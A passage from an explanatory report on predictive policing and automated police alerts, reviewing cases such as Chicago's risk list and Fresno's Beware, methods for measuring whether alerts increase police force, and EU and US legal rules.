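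A low success rate also doesn't prove that a forecast is useless. In Philadelphia's control districts, where officers never saw the maps, the forecast areas and the squares around them covered about 7% of the land and had about 14% of the property crime. That was twice what random squares would have had, even though the trial's rules made the software less accurate than usual. Yet these areas had only one property crime for about every seven shifts and one violent crime for every 19.

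Sending a patrol car to a square marked by the forecast can therefore be sensible, even though a person's presence there is almost no reason to suspect them. An officer who expects imminent danger there will be wrong on nearly every shift.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

To build a personal risk score, analysts first choose an outcome to predict, such as being shot. They find what distinguishes the police records of people who were shot from other people's, and give each feature a weight. Software then adds up the weighted features for each person in the files and ranks people by their totals.

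Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subject List in 2013 with 426 people. The pilot version relied heavily on how many of a person's associates, and of their associates, had become homicide victims. It treated people as associates if police had arrested them together. A later version gave nearly 400,000 people scores of up to 500, using features such as age at the latest arrest, past arrests for violence and the number of times someone had been shot.

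Patrols can distort these scores as they do place forecasts. Suppose two 19-year-old men smoke cannabis with the same friends, but police patrol only the first man's street and arrest him there with two of those friends. If one of the two is later killed, the first man's score goes up. The second man faces much the same danger, but his score doesn't rise because no arrest connects him to the victim.

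Jessica Saunders and her RAND colleagues evaluated the pilot in 2016 by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The programme was meant to protect people from being shot, but those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings. People on the list may also have already been more likely to shoot someone, in ways the comparison did not account for. The evaluation did not establish whether officers used more force on people on the list.

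Little evidence exists on other lists. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), another study of the Chicago pilot, found few earlier tests of whether predictive programmes prevent crime. Chicago stopped using its scores in 2019, and the city's inspector general criticised them for counting arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Colour-coded warnings in Fresno

Police in Fresno, California, tried a program called Beware, which rated the threat from a person or address green, yellow or red for officers responding to a call. It searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media. In January 2016 The Washington Post described a call about a man threatening his former girlfriend. Beware rated him red, and he had a firearm conviction and gang associations, so police brought in a negotiator. The man surrendered and turned out to have a gun.

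The warning may have prevented a shooting, since it gave police a reason to slow down. But the conviction alone would have justified calling a negotiator, and it would have been more informative to officers than the colour.

At a public hearing, a city councillor asked the police chief to look him up in the program. It rated him green but his home yellow, possibly because of someone who had lived there before. Officers sent to that address would have arrived more wary, even though the program had rated the man himself harmless. The chief then said he was working with the vendor to turn off the colours.

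Beware resembles Taylor's dispatch experiment more closely than any place forecast does, because its label concerned a particular person or home and came just before officers arrived. Comparing force on calls with red labels and on similar calls without them would have been very informative, but Fresno's trial did not make this comparison. Counting force after red labels alone would not have shown the label's effect, because some of the people labelled red really were more dangerous.

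### Repeated visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used scores to decide whom deputies should visit at home. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that people gained points for arrests, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being suspects. Appearing in five or more police reports also raised a person's score, even if they were a witness or a victim. Analysts then chose whom to put on the list of people to visit.

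Deputies went to the home of one 15-year-old at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020. They could visit even when no new crime had occurred. They also cited families for problems such as long grass and missing house numbers.

Each additional visit raises the chance that a family will experience force. If each visit had a 1% chance of ending in force, a family visited 21 times would have a 19% chance of experiencing it at least once. The 1% is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published a count of force during the visits. A visit could also produce another report, and enough reports raised the score.

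Four residents sued in 2021. In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted violating their constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and agreed not to restart the programme.

### Whether police allow for gaps in crime data

Police could in principle limit the damage from skewed records by mentally correcting for them. González and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with 182 captains of Colombia's national police, a rank that often commands a station and assigns its patrols. For each of two invented neighbourhoods, the captains saw the number of crimes residents had reported and the share of all crimes this represented. They earned money for picking the neighbourhood with more actual crime.

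Dividing a neighbourhood's crime reports by the share of crimes that residents report corrects for unreported crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 30 reports and a reporting rate of 19% would have had about 158 crimes, more than the 150 in a neighbourhood with 60 reports and a reporting rate of 40%.

When the area with more reports also had more crime, captains were right 77% of the time. When they had to correct for reporting rates, they were right 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The gap persisted among captains who had answered every question about the instructions or the arithmetic correctly, but it largely disappeared among those who used the on-screen calculator.

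Software that corrected for reporting rates didn't solve the problem, because captains who had tended to ignore those rates overrode its advice more than two-thirds of the time when the correction mattered. They overrode only about a fifth of the advice from a version without the correction. Explaining a forecast may not help much either. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, found that no type of explanation gave retired Dutch officers or members of the public an appropriate level of trust in crime forecasts.

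The experiment also reproduced the feedback loop in the captains' predictions. In some rounds, picking a city raised its reporting rate by 15 percentage points in the next round, much as extra patrols uncover more crime. When one city's crimes were also more visible from the start, 37% of captains picked the same city six times in a row, compared with about 3% if they had answered correctly. The captains made predictions but didn't assign real patrols, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra stops such beliefs would cause.

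### The case for forecasting

The captains' mistakes also support the case for forecasts. A department without software still has to decide where to send patrols, and commanders who rely on raw reports and memory can create the same loop. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol was on average fairer than the simpler hot-spot maps that many departments would otherwise use. A department using software can also correct its data once and apply the correction every day, which is much easier than retraining every commander.

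Crime is concentrated in a few places, so patrolling everywhere equally would leave the worst-affected residents with less protection. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review of hot-spot policing in which 80% of the efforts reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias. They defend only forecasts based on the times and places of reported crimes, and say pessimism might be warranted if a program used arrests or personal information.

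This defence is strongest when officers deter crime just by being seen. When researchers asked more than 130 offenders to imagine two police cars passing in quick succession, 63% said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day. Philadelphia's results, though weak, also favour marked cars over unmarked ones. A department could therefore tell officers to park in a square flagged by the forecast, talk to residents and stop people only for what they see them do. This might keep much of the benefit while creating fewer encounters that could end in force than Shreveport's approach did.

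Personal scores are harder to defend this way, because police can hardly act on one without approaching the person or treating them differently. The European Union now bans some predictions of this kind. A score could still do good if it led police to offer help, as Chicago's list was partly meant to do, or to send a negotiator, as in Fresno. Even then, officers should see the record behind the score, not only a colour rating.

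## How to measure whether alerts increase the use of force

A police department could measure much of the effect of alerts by varying their wording at random and counting how often officers then point guns, handcuff people or use other force. Nobody appears to have done this. Shootings are so rare that a study of them would take most cities decades, and the evidence on them will probably have to come from simulators. Departments would also need better records, because the main national forms for reporting force don't appear to include a field for whether a machine's alert led to the encounter.

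### The same scene without the alert

An alert causes force at a scene if officers use force there and would not have done so without the alert. Nobody can observe the same scene both with and without the alert, so researchers have to compare groups of scenes. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have had about the same amount of force under the same conditions.

A city deciding whether to buy a detector needs to compare scenes with an alert to scenes without one. That comparison includes the effect of sending police at all. A vendor deciding whether its alert should say "gun detected" or "object not identified" needs to compare scenes where police respond in both cases and only the alert's wording differs.

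Simply comparing the use of force in districts with and without gunshot sensors can give badly wrong results. Chicago put sensors first in the districts with the most gun violence, so police would probably use more force there than in other districts even if they ignored every alert.

Comparing a city with itself a year earlier avoids that problem, but other events can change how often police use force between the two years. Los Angeles police shot at 47 people in 2025, up from 29 in 2024, according to *LAPD Report Shows Sharp Increase in Officer Shootings* (2026). Other force rose too, partly because of protests against immigration raids. In June 2025 the department recorded 283 uses of force, 137 more than in the previous June, which accounts for most of the year's increase. If the city had switched on a new alert system in January 2025, a researcher comparing the two years would have mistaken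 the effect of the protests for an effect of the system.

Collecting cases that ended badly doesn't help much either. Police Data Archive's *2025 Police Violence Report* counts at least 24 people whom US police killed after using a drone or robot against them. Without the number of similar incidents that ended peacefully, nobody can tell whether the machines made a killing more or less likely.

### Encounters that only happen because of an alert

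Police records usually begin when officers stop someone. This is a serious problem for studying alerts, because alerts also affect whom officers stop.

Suppose sensors in a city pick up 1,000 loud bangs. With the alerts off, police hear about the worst incidents from 911 callers and meet someone at 100 of them. With the alerts on, police still have those 100 encounters, but officers are tenser and use force more often. They also meet people at 300 calmer scenes.

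| | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that happen either way | 100, with force in 10 | 100, with force in 15 |
| Encounters that only an alert creates | None | 300, with force in 3 |
| Force per encounter | 10% | 4.5% |
| Force per bang | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Force per encounter falls by more than half, even though the alerts make officers more forceful in encounters that would have happened anyway and also lead to force in new encounters. Force per bang correctly shows the change in total force, because the alerts don't change the number of bangs.

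Researchers have argued about the same problem in studies of race. The usual method compares recorded stops of Black and Hispanic people with those of white people in similar circumstances. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, pointed out that this method underestimates the racial gap in force if officers need less suspicion to stop someone from a minority, because the white people they stop will then tend to be more threatening than the minority people they stop.

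Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York's stops from 2003 to 2013, which included 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic people. By the usual method, about 10% of these would not have happened if the person had been white. Their correction raised the estimate to 39%, assuming, based on earlier research, that about a third of the stops themselves were discriminatory.

In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) agreed that the usual method could severely underestimate the racial disparity. But they warned that an average effect among people police have already detained can differ greatly from the effects researchers normally estimate. They proposed estimating how many times more likely force is against one racial group than another across all encounters, recorded or not, which requires weaker assumptions.

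The ratio is easier to calculate than it sounds. Almost every use of force involves a stop, so force records can be fairly complete even when encounter records aren't. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) explains that a researcher can work out the rate of police violence for each group of drivers from three numbers: the group's share of violent incidents, its share of all drivers and the overall rate of violence. For alerts, the equivalent is

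risk ratio = odds that a force incident followed an alert / odds that any detected event produced one

If the invented city sent alerts for a random half of 2,000 bangs, it would expect 28 uses of force, 18 after an alert and 10 without one. Because the two groups have the same number of bangs, alerts multiply the use of force by 18/10, or 1.8. The city would not need records of peaceful encounters to calculate this, but it would have to record in each force report whether there had been an alert.

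Without random assignment, alerts could appear to increase the use of force if the officers who volunteer for them are already quicker to use it. Similarly, *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* found that, even after correcting for biased stops, modest differences in which officers meet minority civilians could explain the disparity in force in New York. Census data suggested that differences of that size were possible, but not that they occurred. A study should therefore compare the same officers, or officers on the same kind of shift, with and without alerts.

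Better data on uneventful encounters would help too. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars, then matching their plates to records of stops and force. Plate readers already photograph cars that aren't on any list. A department could keep those readings until it had linked them to later stops, but it would then hold information about many innocent drivers for longer.

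### Using roll-outs, thresholds and shutdowns

Cities rarely install a system everywhere at once, so researchers could study its effect on the use of force with the difference-in-differences method that Topper and Ferrazares applied to response times in Chicago.

*Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) used a staggered roll-out to study a policy that gave officers more contact with residents. Low-level arrests fell, and violent crime barely changed. The study checked its results with difference-in-differences and a synthetic control, a comparison area built from a weighted mix of places that don't yet have the policy.

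Difference-in-differences would give misleading results if a city installs sensors first where violence has just jumped, since violence may then fall back by itself. It would also do so if officers from one district respond to another's alerts, or if reporting of force improves when the new system arrives. In England and Wales, recorded force rose by 9% in the year to March 2025, and the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) attributes this partly to better recording. A study of an alert system introduced that year could easily have attributed the rise to the alerts.

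Alert thresholds allow a cleaner comparison. If a system sends alerts for scores of 0.70 or higher, sounds that score 0.69 and 0.71 should be almost identical, but only those that score 0.71 can lead to an alert. A sudden jump in the use of force at 0.70 would be good evidence that alerts cause it. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that nobody adjusts scores to move them across it. It also requires the vendor to keep readings from below the threshold.

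Verifiers complicate this by cancelling some alerts. Suppose the share of sounds that police respond to jumps by 40 percentage points at the threshold, and the share after which officers point a gun jumps by 0.2 points. Each extra response then raises the chance that officers point a gun by 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 percentage points. This estimate would help in choosing a threshold, but it applies only to borderline sounds and may not hold for alerts with very high scores. The method would be almost useless for Baltimore County's school cameras, where fewer than one flagged object in 1,000 requires police.

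Researchers can also compare the use of force before and after a sudden shutdown, but a change of season can easily distort the comparison, as the argument over Chicago's response times shows. Short, unplanned outages may be better, because researchers can compare the affected hours with the same hours in the weeks before and after. They would have to exclude outages caused by storms, which also keep people indoors. They should count all force in the area, because a detector that is off can't supply a list of gunshots.

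### Randomising the words

Randomising the wording of live alerts is probably the best way to find out how alerts affect officers at the scene. After a verifier confirms an alert, software would randomly choose between two accurate messages, such as "possible handgun, not confirmed" and "dark object in hand, not identified". Police would go to the scene whichever message they received, so the two groups of encounters should be very similar.

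The encounters in each group may differ, because an alert's wording could affect how fast officers drive and whom they stop on arrival. Researchers should therefore count force per alert as well as per encounter. They should also keep every alert in the group the software assigned it to, even if a dispatcher changed the message. Leaving out those alerts could bias the result, since dispatchers may be more likely to rewrite alerts that sound frightening.

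If dispatchers relay both messages as "man with a gun", the trial will find no difference between them, and readers might wrongly conclude that wording doesn't matter. Recording the radio messages would reveal whether dispatchers did this. Officers could also learn about the other wording from colleagues, but assigning one wording to a whole shift would reduce that problem.

In a simulator, researchers can send an officer a false alert without endangering anyone, and they can make shootings common enough to study, as Taylor did. But simulator trials can't establish how large the effect would be on the street. Researchers could combine the two methods, using a simulator trial to find the wordings that cause the most mistaken shootings and a field trial to test whether milder wordings also reduce gun-pointing.

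### When withholding an alert would be unethical

The cleanest way to measure the whole effect of an alert system would be to withhold some alerts at random. But it would be wrong to withhold an alert about a confirmed picture of a gun at a school, because sending it might save a child's life.

Withholding gunshot alerts for a study is harder to justify. Most of them lead to nothing, but some bring help to a person who is bleeding. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's estimate of 85 lives saved a year is uncertain, but it is reason enough not to withhold alerts where a system is already working. A department that can afford sensors in only half its districts could choose those districts by lottery without taking help away from anyone. Researchers in Philadelphia did something similar when they assigned sensors to camera sites partly at random.

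Withholding an assessment from some officers is easier to defend when it is a place forecast or an old personal risk score, because there is little evidence that these help and there is no emergency. If half the officers who look someone up didn't see the person's colour rating but still saw any recorded conviction for violence, they would lose very little.

Sending alerts can also be unethical. A researcher who lowers the alert threshold to collect more data will send armed police to more innocent people, none of whom agreed to take part. An independent board should approve any live trial, look at the results as they come in, and stop the trial if one version clearly leads to more injuries. Officers should never receive an alert that the researchers know to be false, except in a simulator.

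### How many encounters a study needs

Suppose officers use force in 1% of encounters with one wording and 2% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% two-sided test, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

encounters, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the answer is about 2,300 in each group, which a large city could manage.

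Detecting smaller effects or rarer outcomes takes far more data. The Los Angeles police recorded 1,654 uses of force in 1,046,605 stops and calls in 2025, or 0.16%, according to the department's *L.A.P.D. Public Contacts Snapshot* (2026). There were 47 shootings, about one per 22,000 contacts. In Las Vegas, KTNV reported that shootings averaged 0.0008% of police events over five years, or one in 125,000.

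| Outcome | Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Force in 1% of encounters | Rises to 2% | 2,300 |
| Force in 1% of encounters | Rises to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| Any recorded force, Los Angeles rate | Doubles | 15,000 |
| Shootings, Los Angeles rate | Double | 524,000 |
| Shootings, Las Vegas rate | Double | 2.9 million |

To detect even a doubling of police shootings, a trial would need about as many police contacts as Los Angeles has in a year, split evenly between two groups. Alerts are a small fraction of those contacts. Chicago's sensors produced about 38,000 events in 2022, so at the Los Angeles shooting rate a trial there would have needed more than 27 years. The trial could be shorter if police shootings are more common after gunshot alerts than after ordinary calls, but no one knows whether they are. A study that finds "no significant increase in shootings" after a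 year or two therefore offers almost no reassurance.

Pointing a gun is a much more practical outcome to measure than firing one because it happens more often. If Chicago officers pointed a gun after one alert in 160 with one wording and one in 80 with another, a trial would need about 3,700 alerts per group to detect the difference. At the 2022 volume of alerts, that would take ten weeks. The difference in frequency between pointing and firing is even greater in England and Wales, where the Home Office counted 6,884 reports of officers aiming a firearm in a year and four of officers firing one.

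Gun-pointing is an imperfect stand-in for shooting, because a warning might lead officers to draw earlier, from behind cover, and fire less often. It is still worth measuring, because aiming a gun at someone is frightening and dangerous for that person even if the officer doesn't fire.

All these sample sizes assume that encounters are independent, which they won't be if a study assigns whole districts to one system or another, because officers in the same district share commanders, training and habits. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters per district and ρ measures how alike encounters in the same district are. With 500 encounters per district and a ρ of only 0.01, the 2,300 encounters needed in each group become nearly 14,000, or about 28 districts. Chicago has 22 districts in total. Assigning individual alerts or shifts therefore requires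 a much smaller sample.

### What to record about each incident

An auditor should be able to follow one alert from the sensor to the street without relying on anyone's memory. The record would need these items:

| What to record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw reading (the image, sound or plate photograph) | Whether a person could have spotted the mistake |
| Score and threshold | How close the system came to sending nothing |
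| Software version | Whether an update changed how often the system is wrong |
| Exact words and pictures shown | Whether the alert overstated the evidence |
| Recipients, and when each one opened it | Who could have acted on it or stopped it |
| Time of any cancellation, and who saw it | Where a correction got lost |
| What the dispatcher relayed | Whether doubts reached the officers |
| Officers' first action on arrival | Whether they drew guns before seeing any threat |
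| Force used, by each officer on each person | What the encounter led to |
| What officers found | Whether the alert was right, wrong or unconfirmed |

Each alert also needs an identification number that appears in the dispatch system, the stop report and the force report, which would prevent mismatches like those in Chicago's stop reports. The clocks on the camera, phone, dispatch computer and body camera should agree to within a few seconds, because it matters whether an officer drew a gun just before or just after a cancellation arrived.

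Departments would have to keep records of all alerts, including those that led to no force. Records of only the alerts that led to force can explain a single incident, but they can't be used to calculate how often alerts lead to force. When no force was used, keeping a random sample of the images would usually be enough and would intrude on fewer people.

Researchers can partly check the official record against police radio. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues, 2026) collected and automatically transcribed more than 14 million transmissions from 34 US cities over a year. Searching the transcripts for "ShotSpotter" clearly separated cities with a contract from those without one, despite occasional stray mentions. Researchers could use such recordings to compare what a vendor sent with what officers heard.

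Radio is an incomplete source, though. Some departments encrypt their channels, transcripts can contain errors, and an officer who reads an alert on a phone may never mention it aloud. Trujillo and colleagues call their analysis illustrative, but they have kept the original audio, so another team could check the wording of individual messages.

### What the national forms ask

In the United States, the FBI collects use-of-force reports from agencies that choose to take part. Agencies give the reason for the initial contact, and the Police Executive Research Forum, a research group for police leaders, lists routine patrol and traffic stops as examples. Researchers could not tell from an answer like "traffic stop" whether a plate reader had prompted the stop.

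The form would miss most of the relevant incidents. The version that Oklahoma's state investigators use (OSBI, 2022) covers only people who died, were severely injured or had an officer fire a gun at them. Adam Toledo's death would qualify, but the stops of Denise Green, Brittney Gilliam's family and the Kenwood students apparently would not. The recorded times can also be imprecise. Under the Montana Board of Crime Control's *Instructions for Completing Questions*, an agency that doesn't know exactly when the force occurred rounds the time to the nearest hour. Chicago sent officers to about 70 gunshot alerts a day, or roughly three an hour, so a rounded time would often fit several alerts.

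Police in England and Wales record far more. Officers must report handcuffing even when the person cooperates, and drawing a baton even if they don't use it. They also list factors that affected the incident, such as alcohol, drugs or a weapon. The published list has no separate entry for an automated alert. The closest option is "prior knowledge relating to the incident", which could also mean that the officer had met the person before.

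English figures also need care because each report covers one officer's use of force on one person. If eight officers each used force on four teenagers, they would file 32 reports. So an alert that brings more officers to a scene could raise the number of reports even if they use force on no more people. The Home Office estimates that the number of people is around 73% of the number of reports, but only 39% of reports were good enough to use in that estimate. The Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) adds that forces choose their own recording systems and that a report can't show which tactic an officer used for which reason.

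Differing definitions of force make data sources even harder to compare. In the survey by Tapp and Davis, 1.5% of people who had contact with US police in 2022 reported force or a threat of it. That is almost ten times the share of contacts in which Los Angeles police recorded using force in 2025. The survey defines force more broadly and counts people rather than contacts, so the gap doesn't mean that Los Angeles officers use unusually little force or fail to report most of it.

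Adding one question to these forms would help a lot: did an automated alert come before this encounter, and if so, what was its number? The dispatch system should fill in the answer where it can, because officers may not know that a call began with a camera. Officers should not be asked whether the alert influenced them, because Taylor's experiment suggests they may not know.

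## What the law requires of systems whose outputs can lead to force

Laws written for police AI mostly don't cover detectors whose alerts send armed officers to a scene. The European Union's strictest rules probably don't cover gunshot detectors or gun-spotting cameras unless the system itself determines where police go, and those rules don't start to apply until December 2027. The United States has no general federal AI law that binds local police, and British police work mainly under general duties and voluntary guidance. All three jurisdictions limit the stops and force that follow an alert, but courts usually apply those limits only after someone has been harmed.

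### Which threat assessments EU law covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the uses that qualify. Point 6 covers five law enforcement uses: assessing a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling, which means evaluating someone by automated processing of personal data. A microphone that detects a bang and a camera that looks only for gun-shaped objects do none of these things.

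The European Commission reads the list the same way. Draft examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page put gunshot detectors, weapon detectors, number-plate readers and forecasts about places that don't profile anyone outside point 6. The page excludes gunshot detectors because they detect sounds, not people. That distinction makes sense for protecting privacy but works poorly for preventing mistaken force, because officers who respond to a sound still meet people.

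Gun detectors might also count as high-risk under point 5(d), which covers AI that evaluates emergency calls from people, and AI used to dispatch emergency services, including police, or to set their priorities. An automatic alert isn't a call from a person, so a gun detector would have to qualify as a dispatch system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that warns of an emergency qualifies only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. The Commission's example is wildfire software, which is high-risk if it triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff, but not if it only forecasts fires.

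Applied to the systems in earlier sections, the draft would probably give these results:

| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot detector that creates a police dispatch automatically | High-risk | It decides where police go |
| Gunshot detector that shows a dispatcher a location | Unclear | It depends on what the vendor says the alert is for |
| Camera that alerts a school's own guard | Not high-risk | The guard is neither police nor an emergency service |
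| Number-plate reader | Not high-risk | It identifies vehicles |
| Score for a person's risk of being shot | High-risk | It assesses a possible victim |
| Score for a person's risk of offending | High-risk or banned | It depends on the evidence behind the score |

The second row matters most because many gunshot detectors work that way. In Chicago, police treated every confirmed alert as urgent, so in practice the alert determined where officers went. But the Act's test is the purpose the vendor has defined, and a vendor could describe the same product as a source of "situational awareness".

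Vendors could also argue that their systems are exempt. A listed system isn't high-risk if it only does preparatory work and doesn't profile anyone. The Commission's draft would exempt a tool that helps position firefighters before a likely flood or fire, because analysts and a commander assess its output first. A gun-camera vendor could argue that its reviewers play the same role. But the Commission also writes that simply adding a human to the process doesn't qualify a system for the exemption, and that description seems to fit a reviewer who spends seconds on an image much better than a commander planning for next week's weather. The draft doesn't settle whether gun-camera systems would qualify.

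The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators are likely to start from them, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### The ban on some crime predictions

The EU AI Act bans an AI system from predicting that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone sells or uses the system for this purpose, the system assesses the risk that a particular person will offend, and it relies solely on those grounds.

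The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. In the Commission's view, the ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, as when police reasonably suspect the person. A reoffending score for someone with a conviction is therefore high-risk but legal. A score like Chicago's would be more likely to be banned if it predicted offending by people whom police did not suspect of a specific crime. The part of Chicago's score that predicted who would be shot would count as a victim assessment, which the Act allows. Calling a score a list of potential victims would not protect the Florida deputies who visited a teenager 21 times because of one, since the Act's rules depend on what a system is for.

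The ban has applied since February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that, about a year after the ban took effect, no regulator had announced any action under it or the Act's other bans.

### What high-risk status would require

Under the EU AI Act, a vendor of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

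Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it, since people in the shooting experiments described earlier tried to ignore a warning and failed. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also criticises how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between the vendor and the organisation using the system. Even a vendor that explains over-reliance well in its manual can't control how a dispatcher with 20 calls waiting uses the system.

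A police force that uses the system has duties of its own, most of them in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. It must:

- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- suspend the system and tell the vendor and the regulator if normal use may be dangerous
- report serious incidents immediately
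- refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU's register
- assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use, under Article 27

A police force doesn't have to include sensitive operational data when it reports an incident. For systems under point 6, the regulator is usually the data protection authority, and police entries go in a non-public part of the register. A dispatch system under point 5(d) would go in the public part, so which point a gun detector falls under also affects who can find out about it.

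These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that buys a high-risk gunshot detector today could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the duties apply, and a private buyer might never face them if the system's design doesn't change significantly.

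The same amendments let equality bodies and other rights authorities get a system's documentation through the regulator when they need it for their work. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is based, so an American company that supplies a French city must comply.

### American rules for federal, state and city agencies

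The nearest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk list is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep a human able to intervene, and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

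The memorandum would be a good template for police departments, but it binds only federal agencies such as the FBI. It doesn't apply to Chicago's police, Baltimore County's schools or a shopping centre's guards. The 2024 memorandum it replaced listed gunshot detection among the uses presumed to affect people's rights, but it also bound only federal agencies.

State laws regulate number plate readers more strictly than systems that detect guns or gunshots. Under Virginia's 2025 law on plate readers, an alert alone isn't grounds for a stop. Officers must either have a separate reason for suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle matches the record, which is close to what was needed in the San Francisco and Aurora stops. Departments must also report each year how many vehicles they stopped because of alerts. A similar reporting rule for gunshot detectors would have given researchers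 the figures they lack. California requires anyone who operates a plate reader, including a private company, to log who looks up its data and why, and lets people sue if a violation harms them.

Some cities regulate surveillance technology in general. Oakland's council must approve a system before police use it, and the department then reports each year on where it used the system, the system's cost, any complaints and whether the system worked. A commission of residents reviews the reports. New York's police must publish a policy for each surveillance technology, and the city's inspector general for police audits compliance, but the council does not vote on individual purchases. Neither law focuses on the use of force, so a department can file a complete report without counting how often officers drew guns after an alert.

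Recent proposals for schools would mostly add detectors. In March, Blad (2026) reported in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that Georgia's House had passed a bill requiring weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools, and that lawmakers in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills. The Georgia bill would allow ordinary metal detectors as well as AI. Its sponsor, Chuck Efstration, argued that courthouses already screen people at the door, even though no entrance is perfectly secure. He represents the area around Apalachee High School, where a shooting killed four people in 2024. Students from the school told lawmakers that detectors made them feel safer.

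The case for screening is reasonable, but no federal agency tracks how many schools use AI detectors. A state that requires detectors should therefore also require schools to report false alarms and what police did in response. Without those reports, the state will pay for thousands of new alerts a day and have to rely on news coverage to learn about mistakes.

### When an alert can justify a stop or force

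In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits what police can do with an alert, regardless of how the detector itself is regulated. Officers need reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone briefly. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller had reliable knowledge of a crime. The Court also refused to relax the rule for reports of guns.

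Police can look at a camera's picture and find out how often the system is right, which they cannot do with an anonymous caller. The system's accuracy record helps police only if it is good. A court that learned how few of Baltimore County's camera alerts had needed police could reasonably ask for more evidence than the alert.

Another weakness of gunshot alerts is that they don't describe anyone. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a stop in Peoria, Illinois, by an officer who was responding to a ShotSpotter alert before dawn and saw a single car leaving the area. The court relied on the alert together with the officer's nearness to the scene, the time and the empty streets, and it doubted that a single alert would have been enough on its own.

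Errors can also occur when an alert is passed from the reviewer to patrol officers. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin, but the stop is unlawful if the people who issued the bulletin lacked reasonable suspicion. An officer who acts in good faith may still have a defence against a claim for damages. By the same reasoning, a stop based on a cancelled alert could be unlawful without the officer being liable for damages.

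Once police have stopped someone, courts apply *Graham v. Connor* (1989) and judge any force by whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used it, given the seriousness of the suspected crime, the threat and any resistance. A wrong alert can therefore make force lawful, since a reasonable officer who has been told about a gun will expect one. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected judging a shooting only by the moment of danger. Courts must now consider the events leading up to the shooting, which gives lawyers a better reason to ask what the alert contained and who doubted it.

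Under European human rights law, courts look more closely at the people who passed on the information. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the killing of three unarmed IRA members by soldiers in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed the three could set off a car bomb by remote control, because their superiors had presented guesses about the plot as facts. By ten votes to nine, the court found that the soldiers' honest belief excused them but that the authorities had violated the right to life, partly by making too little allowance for the chance that they were wrong. The case involved a military operation rather than a classifier, but it closely resembles the warehouse example, in which "could be a phone" becomes "man with a gun". The judgment applies across the EU and in Britain.

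### Britain's general duties

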